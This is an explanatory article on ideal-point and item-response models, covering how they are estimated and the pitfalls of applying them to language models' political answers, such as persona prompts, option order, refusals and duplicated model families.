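# Ideal-point models of language models' political positions: a line or a circle?

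## What an ideal point is and why one is estimated for a language model

An ideal point is the position in a political space that best accounts for how someone votes or answers questions. Political scientists estimate ideal points for legislators and judges from their recorded votes, usually on a line with the left at one end and the right at the other. More recently, researchers have put bills and survey questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and placed the language models on the same line as senators and voters. The statistical methods used to estimate these positions are called ideal-point models. An analyst using them doesn't have to decide which answers are left-wing, but does have to choose how many dimensions the space has and whether it is a straight line, a plane or another shape, such as a circle.

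### From a table of votes to a position

An ideal-point model takes a table of responses as its input. Each row is a respondent, such as a legislator, a survey participant or a language model. Each column is an item, either a bill they vote on or a question they answer. Here is an invented example.

| | Raise the minimum wage | Cut the top rate of income tax | Nationalise the railways |
|---|---|---|---|
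| Ana | yes | no | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Carla | yes | yes | no |
| Dan | no | yes | no |

Ana and Ben agree on two items out of three, as do Ben and Carla, and Carla and Dan. Ana and Carla agree on only one, as do Ben and Dan, and Ana and Dan agree on none. If people who agree more are placed closer together on a line, the only order that works is Ana, Ben, Carla, Dan, or its reverse. Finding this order doesn't require knowing what a minimum wage is. The answers also show that a yes on the tax cut points the opposite way from a yes on the other two items, because people who favour the cut tend to reject the other two. Deciding which end to call left requires reading the items or adding anchor respondents, meaning people or parties with known politics.

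The arrangement gives an order but no distances. Ben might be right beside Ana or most of the way to Carla. Poole and Rosenthal (1983), in *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis*, point out the paradox that if everyone always voted for the nearer alternative, the votes would never reveal where the alternatives lie. Estimating distances requires some error in the responses. A respondent close to the dividing line on an item will sometimes give the unexpected answer, and a respondent far from it hardly ever will, so the rate of unexpected answers gives information about distance.

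Ideal-point models therefore work with probabilities. They assume a latent (not directly observed) space and give every respondent a position in it. Each item has a response function, a curve giving the probability of a yes at each position. For the railways, the curve would be high at Ana's end and low at Dan's. An item's discrimination is how sharply it separates respondents at different positions. If people answered an item regardless of their politics, its curve would be flat, its discrimination would be close to zero, and the answers would barely shift anyone's estimated position. In *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, Gerrish and Blei (2012) call discrimination "polarity". They call the other property of a bill its "popularity"; when it is high, nearly everyone votes yes, whatever their position.

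All of these quantities are unknown at the start, and the model estimates them together. In the Bayesian version of the method, the analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns before seeing the data. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) describes the usual prior for an ideal point, a standard bell curve centred on zero, under which about 95 percent of respondents are expected to fall between −2 and 2. Combining the prior with the votes gives the posterior, the distribution over the same unknowns given the data. A respondent's posterior is still wide after three answers and usually narrow after several hundred.

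With thousands of unknowns, the posterior has no neat formula, so a computer draws samples from it. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) explain the method in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*. Ordinary regression would give the legislators' positions if the properties of the bills were known, and the properties of the bills if the positions were known. So the computer starts from an arbitrary guess and alternates between the two, each time drawing a random value from the plausible range given by the regression instead of taking the single best one. After enough rounds, each combination of values comes up about as often as its posterior probability implies. The average of the draws is the estimate, and their spread measures its uncertainty. For the US Senate of 1999–2000, they ran half a million rounds and kept every thousandth. By counting the draws in which Susan Collins was the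 median senator, they put the probability that she held that position at 0.98.

### Roll-call scaling from NOMINATE to Bayes

Researchers were drawing spatial pictures of votes as early as the 1920s. Guttman scaling, a popular later technique, looks for sets of votes that line up as neatly as the invented table above, but real votes don't line up quite that neatly. As Poole and Rosenthal explain, an analyst who insists on perfect scales may find several of them in data that have one true dimension plus some error, and conclude that politics is more complicated than it is. They started instead from a model of the individual choice, in which each legislator favours the nearer alternative, subject to random error. Their program, NOMINATE, searches for the positions that make the recorded votes most probable. They tried it on Senate votes from 1979 to 1981. Their article (Poole and Rosenthal,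 1985) is the usual starting point for the modern literature.

Voteview's *About the project* compares the output of DW-NOMINATE, the later version of the program, to a road map on which members of Congress with similar voting records are close together. The map's main dimension has run from liberal to conservative through most of American history, and a second has picked up splits within the parties over issues such as slavery, currency and civil rights. Lewis, Poole and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime NOMINATE Ideology and Related Data*, still update the scores as Congress votes.

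Researchers turned to Bayesian statistics because the uncertainty in ideal-point estimates was hard to measure. A one-dimensional model of 100 senators and 534 roll calls already has 1,168 unknowns, and every extra senator or bill adds more, which undermines the standard theory behind margins of error. Clinton and Jackman (2009) add a more philosophical objection. Classical statistics assumes repeated random samples from a population, whereas a roll-call analyst typically gathers some or all of the votes a legislature recorded. Bayesian inference doesn't need that assumption. The change of method hardly moved the estimated positions. For the 1999–2000 House, Clinton and colleagues' estimates correlated at 0.996 with those from a version of NOMINATE. When there are plenty of votes and one dimension fits them well, the choice of estimation procedure makes very little difference, but the assumptions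 about the space can still matter.

Researchers in educational testing had separately developed the same mathematics. In item response theory, a student has an ability, a question has a difficulty and a discrimination, and the probability of a correct answer depends on all three. If a legislator replaces the student and a bill replaces the question, ability becomes the ideal point. The models are equivalent, as Clinton and colleagues note, though test designers mostly want to learn about the questions and political scientists about the people. Bills also have no correct answer. A test question that strong students get wrong more often than weak ones is probably flawed, but a bill that the right supports and the left opposes is just as useful as the reverse.

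### Tests with a fixed key

Many studies of language models' politics have used a simpler method, a questionnaire whose author decided beforehand how to score each answer. The best known is the Political Compass, a website with 62 propositions and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It returns two scores between −10 and 10, one for economic views, from left to right, and one for social views, from libertarian to authoritarian.

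The website keeps its scoring formula private, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 random sets of answers and inferred the weights from the resulting scores. These weights reproduced the scores of 50 held-out sets with a typical error of about 0.003 points. Only 18 propositions count towards the economic score, compared with 43 for the social score. Switching between the two extreme answers to an economic proposition moves the economic score by 1.11 points on average, while the same switch on a social proposition moves the social score by 0.47. One proposition, about restricting the power of multinationals to create monopolies, affects neither score.

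*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) draws up a different key for the same 62 propositions, coding 36 as right-leaning, 20 as left-leaning and 6 as having no political content. The website ignores only one proposition, so at least five of those six move a respondent's position on the compass. Neither key is obviously wrong, but each is an opinion about what the propositions measure, formed before anyone answered them.

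An ideal-point model estimates both the weight and the direction of each item from the answers. In the House data above, Clinton and colleagues found that 1,007 of 1,073 roll calls clearly separated members along the line. The other 66 had little effect on members' estimated positions, and nobody had to pick them out by hand. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) makes the same case for scoring language models with item response theory, because unweighted scoring treats every question as equally informative, while item response theory uses the data to estimate each question's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates respondents.

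The advantage of the fixed key is that it can score a single respondent on its own, and the score doesn't change when other respondents join the study. Estimated weights, however, depend on which respondents are included. Items that divide Democrats from Republicans may poorly separate a dozen language models that mostly agree with one another, and an ideal-point model fitted to those dozen alone might produce a main dimension that has little to do with left and right.

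A position near the centre is hard to interpret under either approach, because a model can land there without being centrist. Debevc and colleagues warn that a model that guesses at random, or always picks the first option listed, ends up in the middle of the compass once the researchers average over different orderings of the options. Such a model would probably land near the middle of an ideal-point scale too, but there the analyst can check how well the estimated position predicts the answers. For a random guesser, the prediction would be little better than a coin toss.

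### Why estimate one for a language model

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, object to talk of "political bias" because bias means departure from a true or neutral value, and nobody has a good definition of political neutrality. An ideal point avoids this problem because it locates a respondent relative to other respondents. To make the comparison, they gave 43 language models three sets of items: 1,221 bills on which members of Congress had voted, cases that the Supreme Court had decided, and 46 questions from a large survey of American voters. They can then describe a model as "about as left-wing as this group of senators", which is much easier to interpret than a score of −3.2 on a political compass.

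Aldahoul and colleagues define a language model's ideology by its behaviour, as a fairly stable pattern in the positions it expresses, and make no claim about underlying beliefs. Roll-call analysis has always worked this way, since nobody observes a senator's convictions. But a senator has one voting record, while a model's answers change with the wording of the prompt and the role it assigns. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as positions in a role, such as a voter or a member of the House. The same model given two different prompts can be treated as two respondents in the statistical analysis.

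### What the analyst decides in advance

A fourth column in the invented table could hold an item on which Ana and Dan say yes while Ben and Carla say no. The item might be leaving a trade agreement, which Ana opposes on behalf of workers and Dan on behalf of national sovereignty. Their current order on the line can't produce this pattern. An analyst can keep the line and treat the item as noise, or accept new positions that place Ana and Dan closer together. The analyst can also add a second dimension for trade, or bend the line into a circle so that Ana and Dan become neighbours. Ana may look extreme under one of these choices and fairly moderate under another, even though the answers are the same.

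This happened to Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and three other left-wing Democrats. In 2019 they were the only members of their party to join nearly all the Republicans in voting against an emergency spending bill. Lewis (2026) explains in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates* that NOMINATE counted these as conservative votes. Moving the four towards the Republicans made these few votes much less improbable and reduced accuracy only slightly on the many others where they had sided with the left of their party, so NOMINATE placed them closer to the Republicans.

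Fowler and Lewis (2026), in *Accounting for Protest Voting in the U.S. Congress*, measured how much members' estimated positions depend on the assumption. In the House of 2021–22, a standard item response model ranks the six members of the "Squad", the progressive group around Ocasio-Cortez, between 56th and 187th most liberal. Fowler and Lewis allowed members of the majority party some probability of voting no in protest whenever at least 90 percent of their party votes yes. With that change, all six ranked among the seven most liberal members, and most other members hardly moved. There is good reason to prefer the second ranking, because it fits what these politicians say they want, and the adjusted scores match non-vote measures of ideology more closely than the standard scores do.

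A model's assumptions can also push people's estimated positions outwards. A standard line model of the 1997–98 Senate shows no overlap between the parties. When Clinton and colleagues allowed for party-specific pressure on close votes, their model placed John Breaux, the most conservative Democrat, roughly level with the most liberal Republicans.

A single position also summarizes some respondents poorly. The one-dimensional model that Gerrish and Blei fitted to House votes from 2009–10 got 98 percent of all votes right but only 80 percent of those cast by Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed military involvement abroad. The model gives Paul a muted position, although his views are firm. A language model placed in the middle may likewise hold moderate positions throughout, or strong ones that cancel out. Anyone who had heard Ocasio-Cortez speak could tell that her score was wrong.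 A language model has no party membership or donors to check its score against, so an error is much easier to miss.

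## Turning a language model's answers into data

Some errors enter the data before anyone fits an ideal-point model. A legislature's clerk records who voted and how, and the analyst downloads the result. With a language model, the researcher has to create the data by deciding what counts as a respondent, writing the questions, and turning an essay or a refusal into a yes, a no or an empty cell.

### What counts as a row

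The simplest table has one row per language model, with its most common answer to each question across all prompts. This is enough to rank models, but it discards the variation between prompts. If each combination of model and prompt gets its own row, one model has several ideal points, and the analyst can see how far apart they are.

A model's answers can vary widely when the prompt assigns a persona. With no persona, Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized Google model, scores −2.73 on the economic axis of the Political Compass. Debevc and colleagues moved it to +6.94 with a laissez-faire persona and to −7.42 with a Marxist one. Averaging these answers into one row of data would make little sense. A persona's answers are also a poor substitute for those of the people it is named after. When told to answer as an authoritarian leftist, the seven larger models in their study leaned left on 74 percent of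 the economic propositions but took the authoritarian side on only 48 percent of the social ones, about what chance would give.

A researcher could give every sampled answer its own row, since the same prompt can produce different replies, but this usually adds very little. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which used moral questions, 82.7 percent of model-question pairs gave the same answer in all 33 draws, even though 12 of the draws reversed the order of the options. If an analyst asks a model 50 questions 33 times each and enters all 1,650 answers as separate evidence about one respondent, the margin of error on its position shrinks by a factor of almost six, the square root of 33, though the model gave nearly the same 50 answers each time. It is safer to enter the share of yes answers for each question and give it the weight of a single answer.

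A model that repeats its answer to one prompt may still answer differently when the wording changes slightly. Debevc and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. At low temperatures, the models answered each prompt more consistently but were more sensitive to small changes in the prompt. For the capable models, total volatility stayed roughly the same across temperatures.

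### Why one model is not enough

A table with only one row can't establish the political position of the language model in it. Suppose the model says yes to a higher minimum wage and no to a lower top rate of tax. It may be on the left, or it may be a centrist answering two questions on which nearly everyone agrees with it. Each item's popularity and discrimination are unknown, and the researcher has only one answer per item from which to estimate both. Whatever position the researcher proposes, some set of item properties will explain the row perfectly. Asking repeatedly doesn't help, because if the model says yes 80 percent of the time, a response function can pass through 80 percent at any point on the line.

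A researcher can fit an ideal-point model to one language model's answers by treating 300 prompts as 300 respondents, but those respondents differ only in how the researcher asked. The main dimension could reflect a tendency to agree with statements or to pick the first option. Adding different language models is better, provided they disagree with one another about politics.

Using human respondents as anchors solves more of the problem. One approach is to put people and language models in the same table, as Aldahoul and colleagues did with their survey questions. Another is to estimate the items' properties from people's answers alone, hold those properties fixed, and then place each language model. This second approach can place a single model, and adding another doesn't move it.

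Both approaches assume that a question measures political position in the same way for a language model as for a person. Among voters, views on gun control may predict views on abortion. If a language model's answers on the two are unrelated, weights learned from voters will misplace the model. Educational testers call this problem differential item functioning. Aldahoul and colleagues also found that estimates of where language models stand varied with the group of people used for comparison.

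### Forced choices and open answers

Most researchers make the model pick from a list because the answers are then easy to tabulate. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) found that models gave very different results on the Political Compass when they could answer freely, and that the results depended on exactly how the researcher forced a choice.

In their main experiment, Debevc and colleagues read off the probability that a model assigned to each of the four permitted answers, without having it write anything. In a smaller experiment in English, the model first wrote a reply and then chose the option that best matched it. When the models also reasoned before replying, their positions were 1.91 points further left and 1.54 points more libertarian than under the direct method. Only 12 prompts per model were exactly comparable, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Without the reasoning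 step, the shifts were smaller and might be zero.

Researchers also have to code open answers. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 1,320 hand-labelled answers to sort replies into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. It did well on a separate test set, but only after they discarded every answer on which its confidence was below 90 percent, which removed about a third of their data. They lost a large share of the answers from base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, because the classifier's confidence was too low or the answers were off topic. If unclear answers are often hedged, discarding them also removes some of the moderation the study should measure.

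More realistic tasks leave other gaps in the data. *IssueBench* (2025) combines 212 political issues with 1,000 templates for the kind of writing requests people send to chatbots. Each model tested was consistent on at least 70 percent of the issues, meaning that at least half its replies on an issue took the same stance. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, was consistent on 180 issues, but it was consistently for or against on only 111. It tended to stay neutral or ambivalent on contested issues such as the ethics of abortion, which an ideal-point analyst most needs.

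Pressure can make models commit more firmly to a stance without moving them much to either side. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) put eight models through 20 role-played political conflicts, each with a looming deadline and a final decision. Commitment to a stance averaged 3.08 out of 5 when the models were asked directly and 4.47 during the role play, but their average political score moved by only 0.61 points on a 200-point scale between the first stage and the last. Rewording a scenario changed the scores more in the later stages, however.

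### Refusals

When a model refuses a question, an ideal-point program normally skips the empty cell. Skipping it is harmless if, given the model's other answers, the refusal is unrelated to the answer it would have given. That is unlikely to hold for language models. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models on 107 issues. On 19 of the issues, one model refused to take a position in more than 30 percent of its responses. Its refusals were especially common on controversial political issues, while the other models rarely refused. If the program skips these refusals, that model's estimated position rests mainly on less divisive questions.

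Coding a refusal as a middle answer is worse, because it assumes that a model that refuses to answer is centrist. A refusal can also be informative, for instance if a model refuses to criticise one party but criticises the other. One remedy is to model refusals in a separate stage, as *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* does.

Reading answers from a model's probabilities hides refusals. Debevc and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the four permitted answers so that they add up to one, which means that a model that would almost certainly have refused still gets a complete row of data. They did search for refusal phrases in the authoritarian-left persona's written replies to social propositions, and found refusals in 0.04 percent of cases, so hidden refusals were probably rare, at least for these models.

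### Order, wording and language

Debevc and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how much the prompt affects a model's answers. They varied eight features of the prompt, including the language, the instructions, the answer keys and the order of the options. The settings combine into 134,400 possible prompts, so they drew 300 configurations spread evenly across them. They did this for each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models, at three levels of numerical precision, with no persona and with each of five personas. Every configuration covered all 62 propositions, and each of the 14 languages appeared in about 21 of the 300.

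They then split the variance of a model's position. If C is the position on one axis and s is the prompt configuration, then

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

The first term is the uncertainty within a prompt, which is large when the model spreads its probability over several answers. The second is how much the average position varies between prompts. This second term has two parts, the variation that the varied features explain and a remainder. The economic axis had more uncertainty within prompts and a smaller remainder than the social axis, and their totals were similar.

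Changing only the language often moved a position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. That is small compared with the 14 points between Gemma's Marxist and laissez-faire personas, and the personas usually kept their order across languages. But a shift of that size could easily change the ranking of two models with similar positions.

Faulborn and colleagues tested fewer prompt variations on a more diverse set of models, though those models are now rather old. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey. They used each statement in its original form, in a paraphrase, and in a version with the opposite political meaning. They introduced each version in ten ways, which made 30 prompts per statement. Eleven models answered each prompt three times, giving 88,110 answers.

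Changing only the introduction to the prompt could change the result. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the introduction asked for its opinion and far right when it said "please respond". Models trained to follow instructions were steadier, apart from GPT-3.5, and leaned left under most of the introductions. The choice of statements also affected the result. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass statement that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, and with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone. These two answers would move its score in different directions.

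Left-right items may also make language models look more coherent than they are. *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?* (Nikolaev, 2026) uses issues that divide people within the same political camp, such as nuclear power, which France uses and Germany has abandoned. The model places itself on a five-point scale between two opposing stances, so it can't support both. Because the stances have no natural order, Nikolaev presents them in both orders. Both large and small models were often incoherent but rarely chose the neutral option. An ideal-point model on a left-right line would give such items little weight, so much of this incoherence would go unnoticed.

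Order effects vary a great deal between models. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* they were mostly small, but for GPT-5-mini they reached 23.3 percentage points on yes/no questions. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tried five prompting techniques on nine models and 24 political issues, and found that the prompt changed stances on some issues but not others. An average flip rate can therefore hide a few columns that are close to useless.

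Yes/no questions make it hard to tell why a model gave its answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) points out that the verdict, the word "yes" and its printed position all coincide. A model that says yes to "do you approve?" may approve, or it may favour the word or the position. Also asking "do you oppose?" gives only one comparison, which can't separate three causes. The researcher has to vary the words and their positions independently.

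Passing an order test isn't enough either, because a model's answer can still depend on who tells the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that reversing the options flipped a model's verdict on 14.3 percent of difficult moral scenarios, and that training in moral argument, with the model supplying its own reward, cut this to 6.6 percent. But when the researchers described a conflict from each side in turn, the trained model sided with whoever was telling the story 44.0 percent of the time, compared with 45.3 percent before training.

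### How a model that flips becomes a centrist

A researcher could ask a language model ten invented questions, each with a left-wing and a right-wing answer. On five of them most people give the left-wing answer, and on the other five most give the right-wing one. The researcher would ask each question twice, reversing the order of the options the second time.

One respondent is a real moderate, who gives the popular answer every time. The other always picks whichever option comes first.

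| | Left-wing answers, left option first | Left-wing answers, right option first | Total | Estimated position | Answers the position predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 20 | centre | 20 of 20 |
| Picks the first option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 20 | centre | 10 of 20 |

If all ten questions separate people equally sharply, an ordinary line model estimates a respondent's position only from the number of left-wing answers. Both respondents have ten, so the model places both in the centre. The standard error also depends only on that total, so its inverse, which Aldahoul and colleagues use as one measure of ideological inconsistency, would be the same for both.

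The last column distinguishes the two respondents. For a respondent at the centre of the line, the ideal-point model predicts the popular answer to every question, which matches all of the moderate's answers but only half of the other respondent's. The analyst could also keep the two orders as separate rows, and the second respondent would then appear once on the far left and once on the far right.

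If the answer options are shown in only one order, a habit of picking the first option looks like an ideology. Debevc and colleagues calculate that a model which always does this on the standard Political Compass, where the first option is "strongly disagree", scores 0.0 on the economic axis and +4.36 on the social axis, which is clearly authoritarian.

Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model tested, is an example of a false centrist. It sits near the centre, yet it chose a "strongly" option on almost 80 percent of propositions, and only half of its choices pointed towards the libertarian left, the share expected by chance. When told to be a centrist, the much larger Gemma 3 27B chose a "strongly" option only about a quarter of the time, which looks much more like moderation.

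### Which answers count as left

A study with a fixed key must first decide which answers are left-wing. In Faulborn and colleagues' study, two team members labelled the 89 statements separately and reached an agreement score of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good for this kind of work, but they still disagreed on some statements.

A public argument about the same decision followed a Washington Post test in June 2026. *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows* (Vivek, 2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya handled political questions very differently. The Post found that ChatGPT gave only the left-leaning argument 80 percent of the time. Its prompt limited the chatbots' answers to 30 words.

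A critic reran the test on GPT-5.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The share of left-only answers fell to 62 percent without the word limit, and to 34 percent without any of the Post's instructions. The critic then dropped questions where the supposed party line was unpopular within the party, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, and the share fell to 15.8 percent. Under a different scoring, 67.4 percent of the answers to the remaining questions were at least slightly left of centre. The lean seems to be real, but much weaker than you would think from the 80 percent figure.

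Tariffs were harder to resolve. The Post's key treats scepticism about tariffs as left-leaning. The critic replied that there is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, that most Republicans used to cite it, and that Donald Trump's change of policy doesn't make the old Republican view left-wing.

An ideal-point model with human anchors partly addresses this. If Republican voters today mostly favour tariffs and Democrats mostly oppose them, that split sets the item's direction, and opposing tariffs moves a language model's estimated position towards the Democrats. Data from voters surveyed before Trump's rise might give the same item weak discrimination or even the reverse direction. The conquest question would have little effect on the estimate if most people in both parties reject conquest.

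The method can't distinguish whether a model's opposition to tariffs reflects partisanship or repeats economists' findings, because the entry in the table is the same either way. It also can't fix a loaded question or determine how to code an answer that gives both sides and then slightly favors one. I don't think any statistical model could settle whether the tariff answer is biased, because people disagree about what should count as bias.

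### Relatives in the table

Ideal-point models assume that once the positions are known, respondents' remaining errors are independent. Two senators from one state may vote alike, but each decides separately. Language models from one family often share training data and methods, and compressed versions of a model are nearly copies of it. Debevc and colleagues ran each model at three levels of numerical precision, and their measures of the answers' extremity and consistency changed by at most 0.05. Entering those versions as three respondents counts the same evidence three times.

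Under a standard formula from survey sampling, n respondents whose answers correlate at r give about as much information about an item's popularity as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent respondents. Twelve versions of a model with a correlation of 0.9 therefore give about as much information as 1.1 independent respondents.

Duplication can also create a false political dimension. Suppose one company's training makes its models answer in favour of both nuclear power and legal sex work. If twelve of the twenty rows come from that company, the two issues will look closely linked, and the program may fit a major political dimension to what is only a quirk of that company's training. Duplication can also distort a comparison between a line and a circle.

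Models from unrelated developers aren't necessarily independent either. On 26 of *MillStone*'s 107 issues, all nine models' stances were within ten percentage points of one another, so the columns for those issues do almost nothing to distinguish the models. On 12 others, at least two models were more than 80 points apart. Nikolaev also found strong agreement between models wherever they took a stance.

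The simplest way to limit the influence of near-copies is to keep one language model per family, but this discards real differences. Gemma 3 27B's economic choices leaned left 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the smallest model in its family. An analyst can instead refit the ideal-point model several times, leaving out a different family each time, and see whether the items' estimated properties change. Estimating those properties from human respondents alone prevents the language models from influencing them at all.

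## The straight-line model and its extension to several dimensions

The standard ideal-point model describes one respondent choosing between two outcomes. Every item has a yes position and a no position on the line, and a respondent tends to choose the one nearer to their own position. For a rise in the minimum wage, the yes position might lie well to the left, and the no position, which keeps the wage as it is, closer to the centre. Nobody observes these positions, but the model's formula is derived from them, and the formula limits which patterns of answers a line can reproduce.

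### From distances to a probability

Let β be the respondent's ideal point, ψ the yes position and ζ the no position. Clinton and colleagues assume that an outcome loses value with the square of its distance from the ideal point, and they add a random disturbance to each value:

value of yes = −(ψ − β)² + ε

value of no = −(ζ − β)² + ν

The disturbances stand for everything else that affects the choice, such as a local interest or the wording of a prompt. The respondent says yes when yes has the higher value, which happens when ν − ε is smaller than

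(ζ − β)² − (ψ − β)² = ζ² − ψ² + 2(ψ − ζ)β

The β² terms cancel, so the right-hand side is a straight line in β. If σ is the scale of the combined disturbance and G is its cumulative distribution once rescaled to a standard size, then

P(yes) = G(μ + αβ), with α = 2(ψ − ζ)/σ and μ = (ζ² − ψ²)/σ

The notation follows *Spatial Voting Models in Circular Spaces* (Yu and Rodríguez, 2021). The item's discrimination, α, is large when the two positions are far apart or the disturbance is small, and positive when the yes position is to the right of the no position. The quantity μ sets the probability that a respondent at zero says yes. A respondent halfway between ψ and ζ says yes half the time.

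Suppose the disturbance is normal with σ = 1, the yes position is 0.375 and the no position is −0.375. Then μ = 0 and α = 1.5. A respondent at −1 says yes with probability 0.07, a respondent at 0 with probability 0.50, and a respondent at 1 with probability 0.93. If μ were 1 instead, the same three respondents would say yes with probabilities 0.31, 0.84 and 0.99. This item gets more yes answers, and it mainly separates the left from everyone else.

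Positions of 0.75 and −0.75 with σ = 2 would give the same μ and α as the original pair. The answers can therefore be used to estimate an item's response function, but not the positions of its two outcomes.

Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity*, derive the other common version. They give each disturbance a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the difference between two of these follows a logistic distribution. The formula becomes

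P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ + αβ))

This is the two-parameter model from educational testing. With μ = 0 and α = 1.5 it gives 0.18, 0.50 and 0.82, a gentler slope than before. Multiplying α by about 1.7 makes the two curves nearly identical. Luque and Sosa (2022) conclude in their review of the method, *Operationalizing Legislative Bodies*, that on a line the two versions differ in little more than scale. The choice between them rarely affects the estimated positions, but discrimination values from a normal model and a logistic one aren't directly comparable.

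### Priors and the sampler

The priors on the item parameters μ and α are usually normal, like the standard normal prior on the ideal points. Luque and Sosa recommend a mean of zero and a variance of 25 for every μ and α, which constrains them very little.

To alternate between items and respondents, the sampler adds an unknown z for each answer, which is the difference in value between yes and no, divided by σ. Each round has three steps.

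1. For every answer, it draws z from a normal curve centred on μ + αβ, keeping only values above zero for a yes and below zero for a no.
2. For every item, it regresses the z values on the ideal points and draws a new μ and α.
3. For every respondent, it holds the items fixed and draws a new β.

With the standard normal prior, the draw in step 3 comes from a normal distribution with

mean = Σ αⱼ(zⱼ − μⱼ) / (1 + Σ αⱼ²) and variance = 1 / (1 + Σ αⱼ²)

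where the sums run over the items the respondent answered. Each item affects the position in proportion to its discrimination, and an item with α = 0 drops out. The 1 in the denominator comes from the prior and pulls the respondent towards zero. With twenty items at α = 1.5 the squares sum to 45, so the pull is slight. If a language model refuses eighteen of them, the squares sum to 4.5 and the prior supplies 18 percent of the total weight. Such a model will tend to look like a centrist partly because there's so little evidence that it is anything else.

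Sampling was once slow, and Clinton and colleagues' run for the US Senate of 1999–2000 took just over three hours. In 2026, Seo, Lee and colleagues replaced the sampling with a faster approximation, whose standard errors closely match those from repeated simulation. The faster method is useful for large legislatures or surveys, but a table of a few dozen language models is small enough for the original sampler.

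### Fixing the shift, scale and direction

The answers alone don't determine the numbers on the line. In the worked example, if the respondents at −1, 0 and 1 moved to 9, 10 and 11 and μ changed from 0 to −15, every probability would stay the same. Doubling all the positions and halving α would also leave the probabilities unchanged, as would reversing the signs of both, which swaps left and right.

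Clinton and colleagues fixed Ted Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at 1 in their analysis of the 1997–98 Senate. Fixing two respondents sets the shift, scale and direction. Another option is to give the ideal points a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, but this does not set the direction, so the analyst must also place a known respondent on the correct side. Otherwise the sampler may switch between the two mirror-image solutions, which would put everyone's average position near zero.

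These conventions limit what an analyst can say about change. In May 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican party, and Clinton and colleagues estimated all the senators' positions before and after. They couldn't tell from the votes whether the whole Senate had moved right or the new proposals had moved left by the same amount, so they standardised each period separately and reported only relative movement. Jeffords moved left, as expected, but several senators who stayed in their parties also moved a long way. Tom Daschle, who became majority leader, went from roughly the 10th most liberal senator to the 41st.

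The same difficulty arises in comparing two generations of language models. If every model moved left by the same amount between versions, estimates standardised separately for each generation would show no change. To detect the shift, the analyst needs anchor respondents whose positions did not change, or must fix some items' properties at the values estimated from the earlier data.

### Why the response function can't turn back

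The β² terms cancel, so the probability of a yes is a monotone function of β, rising when α is positive and falling when α is negative.

This has odd consequences far from the centre. In the worked example, a respondent at 10 is 9.625 units from the yes position and 10.375 from the no position. The squared distances differ by 15, so the model predicts a yes with near certainty, even though someone that extreme might find both outcomes about equally bad. NOMINATE instead uses a bell-shaped value, which flattens out at long distances, so a very distant respondent becomes almost indifferent. The probability then moves back towards 50 percent but never crosses it.

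An ends-against-the-middle item doesn't fit this shape. Suppose five respondents sit at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and only the two at the ends say yes. A rising curve fits the yes at 2 but not the one at −2, and a falling curve does the reverse. The best-fitting curve is flat, with α = 0 and a 40 percent chance of a yes for everybody. The item then has no influence on anyone's estimated position and seems to have no political content, even though it separates the two ends from the middle perfectly.

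Votes like the one on the 2019 spending bill, when four left-wing Democrats sided with the Republicans, distort the estimated positions more. Most members still split along left-right lines, so the item keeps a high discrimination, and the few rebels' votes count as strong evidence that they belong closer to the other party.

A few such votes can make a radical look more moderate than a mainstream respondent. Suppose there are 100 items, all with μ = 0 and α = 1.5, where yes is the right-wing answer. A mainstream left-winger gives the right-wing answer to five of them, and a radical gives it to ten, each time in protest because the left-wing option doesn't go far enough. Ignoring the small effect of the prior, the mainstream respondent's position solves G(1.5β) = 0.05, so β = −1.10, and the radical's solves G(1.5β) = 0.10, so β = −0.85. Yu and Rodríguez argue that this misplacement is unavoidable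 on a line, where a legislator who votes with the other side against their own can only be a moderate.

The same thing could happen to a left-leaning language model that opposed a trade agreement on behalf of workers, if most of the other opponents in the table were nationalists.

One repair keeps the line and discounts the awkward answers. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, add a separate adjustment γ for every single vote:

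P(yes) = G(μ + αβ + γ)

The method adds a fixed penalty for each nonzero adjustment, so nearly all the adjustments stay at exactly zero. It adjusts for a vote only when that vote differs from what was expected by more than a set threshold, and the vote then has much less influence on the legislator's estimated position. In simulations, the estimated positions stayed accurate even with a high proportion of protest votes.

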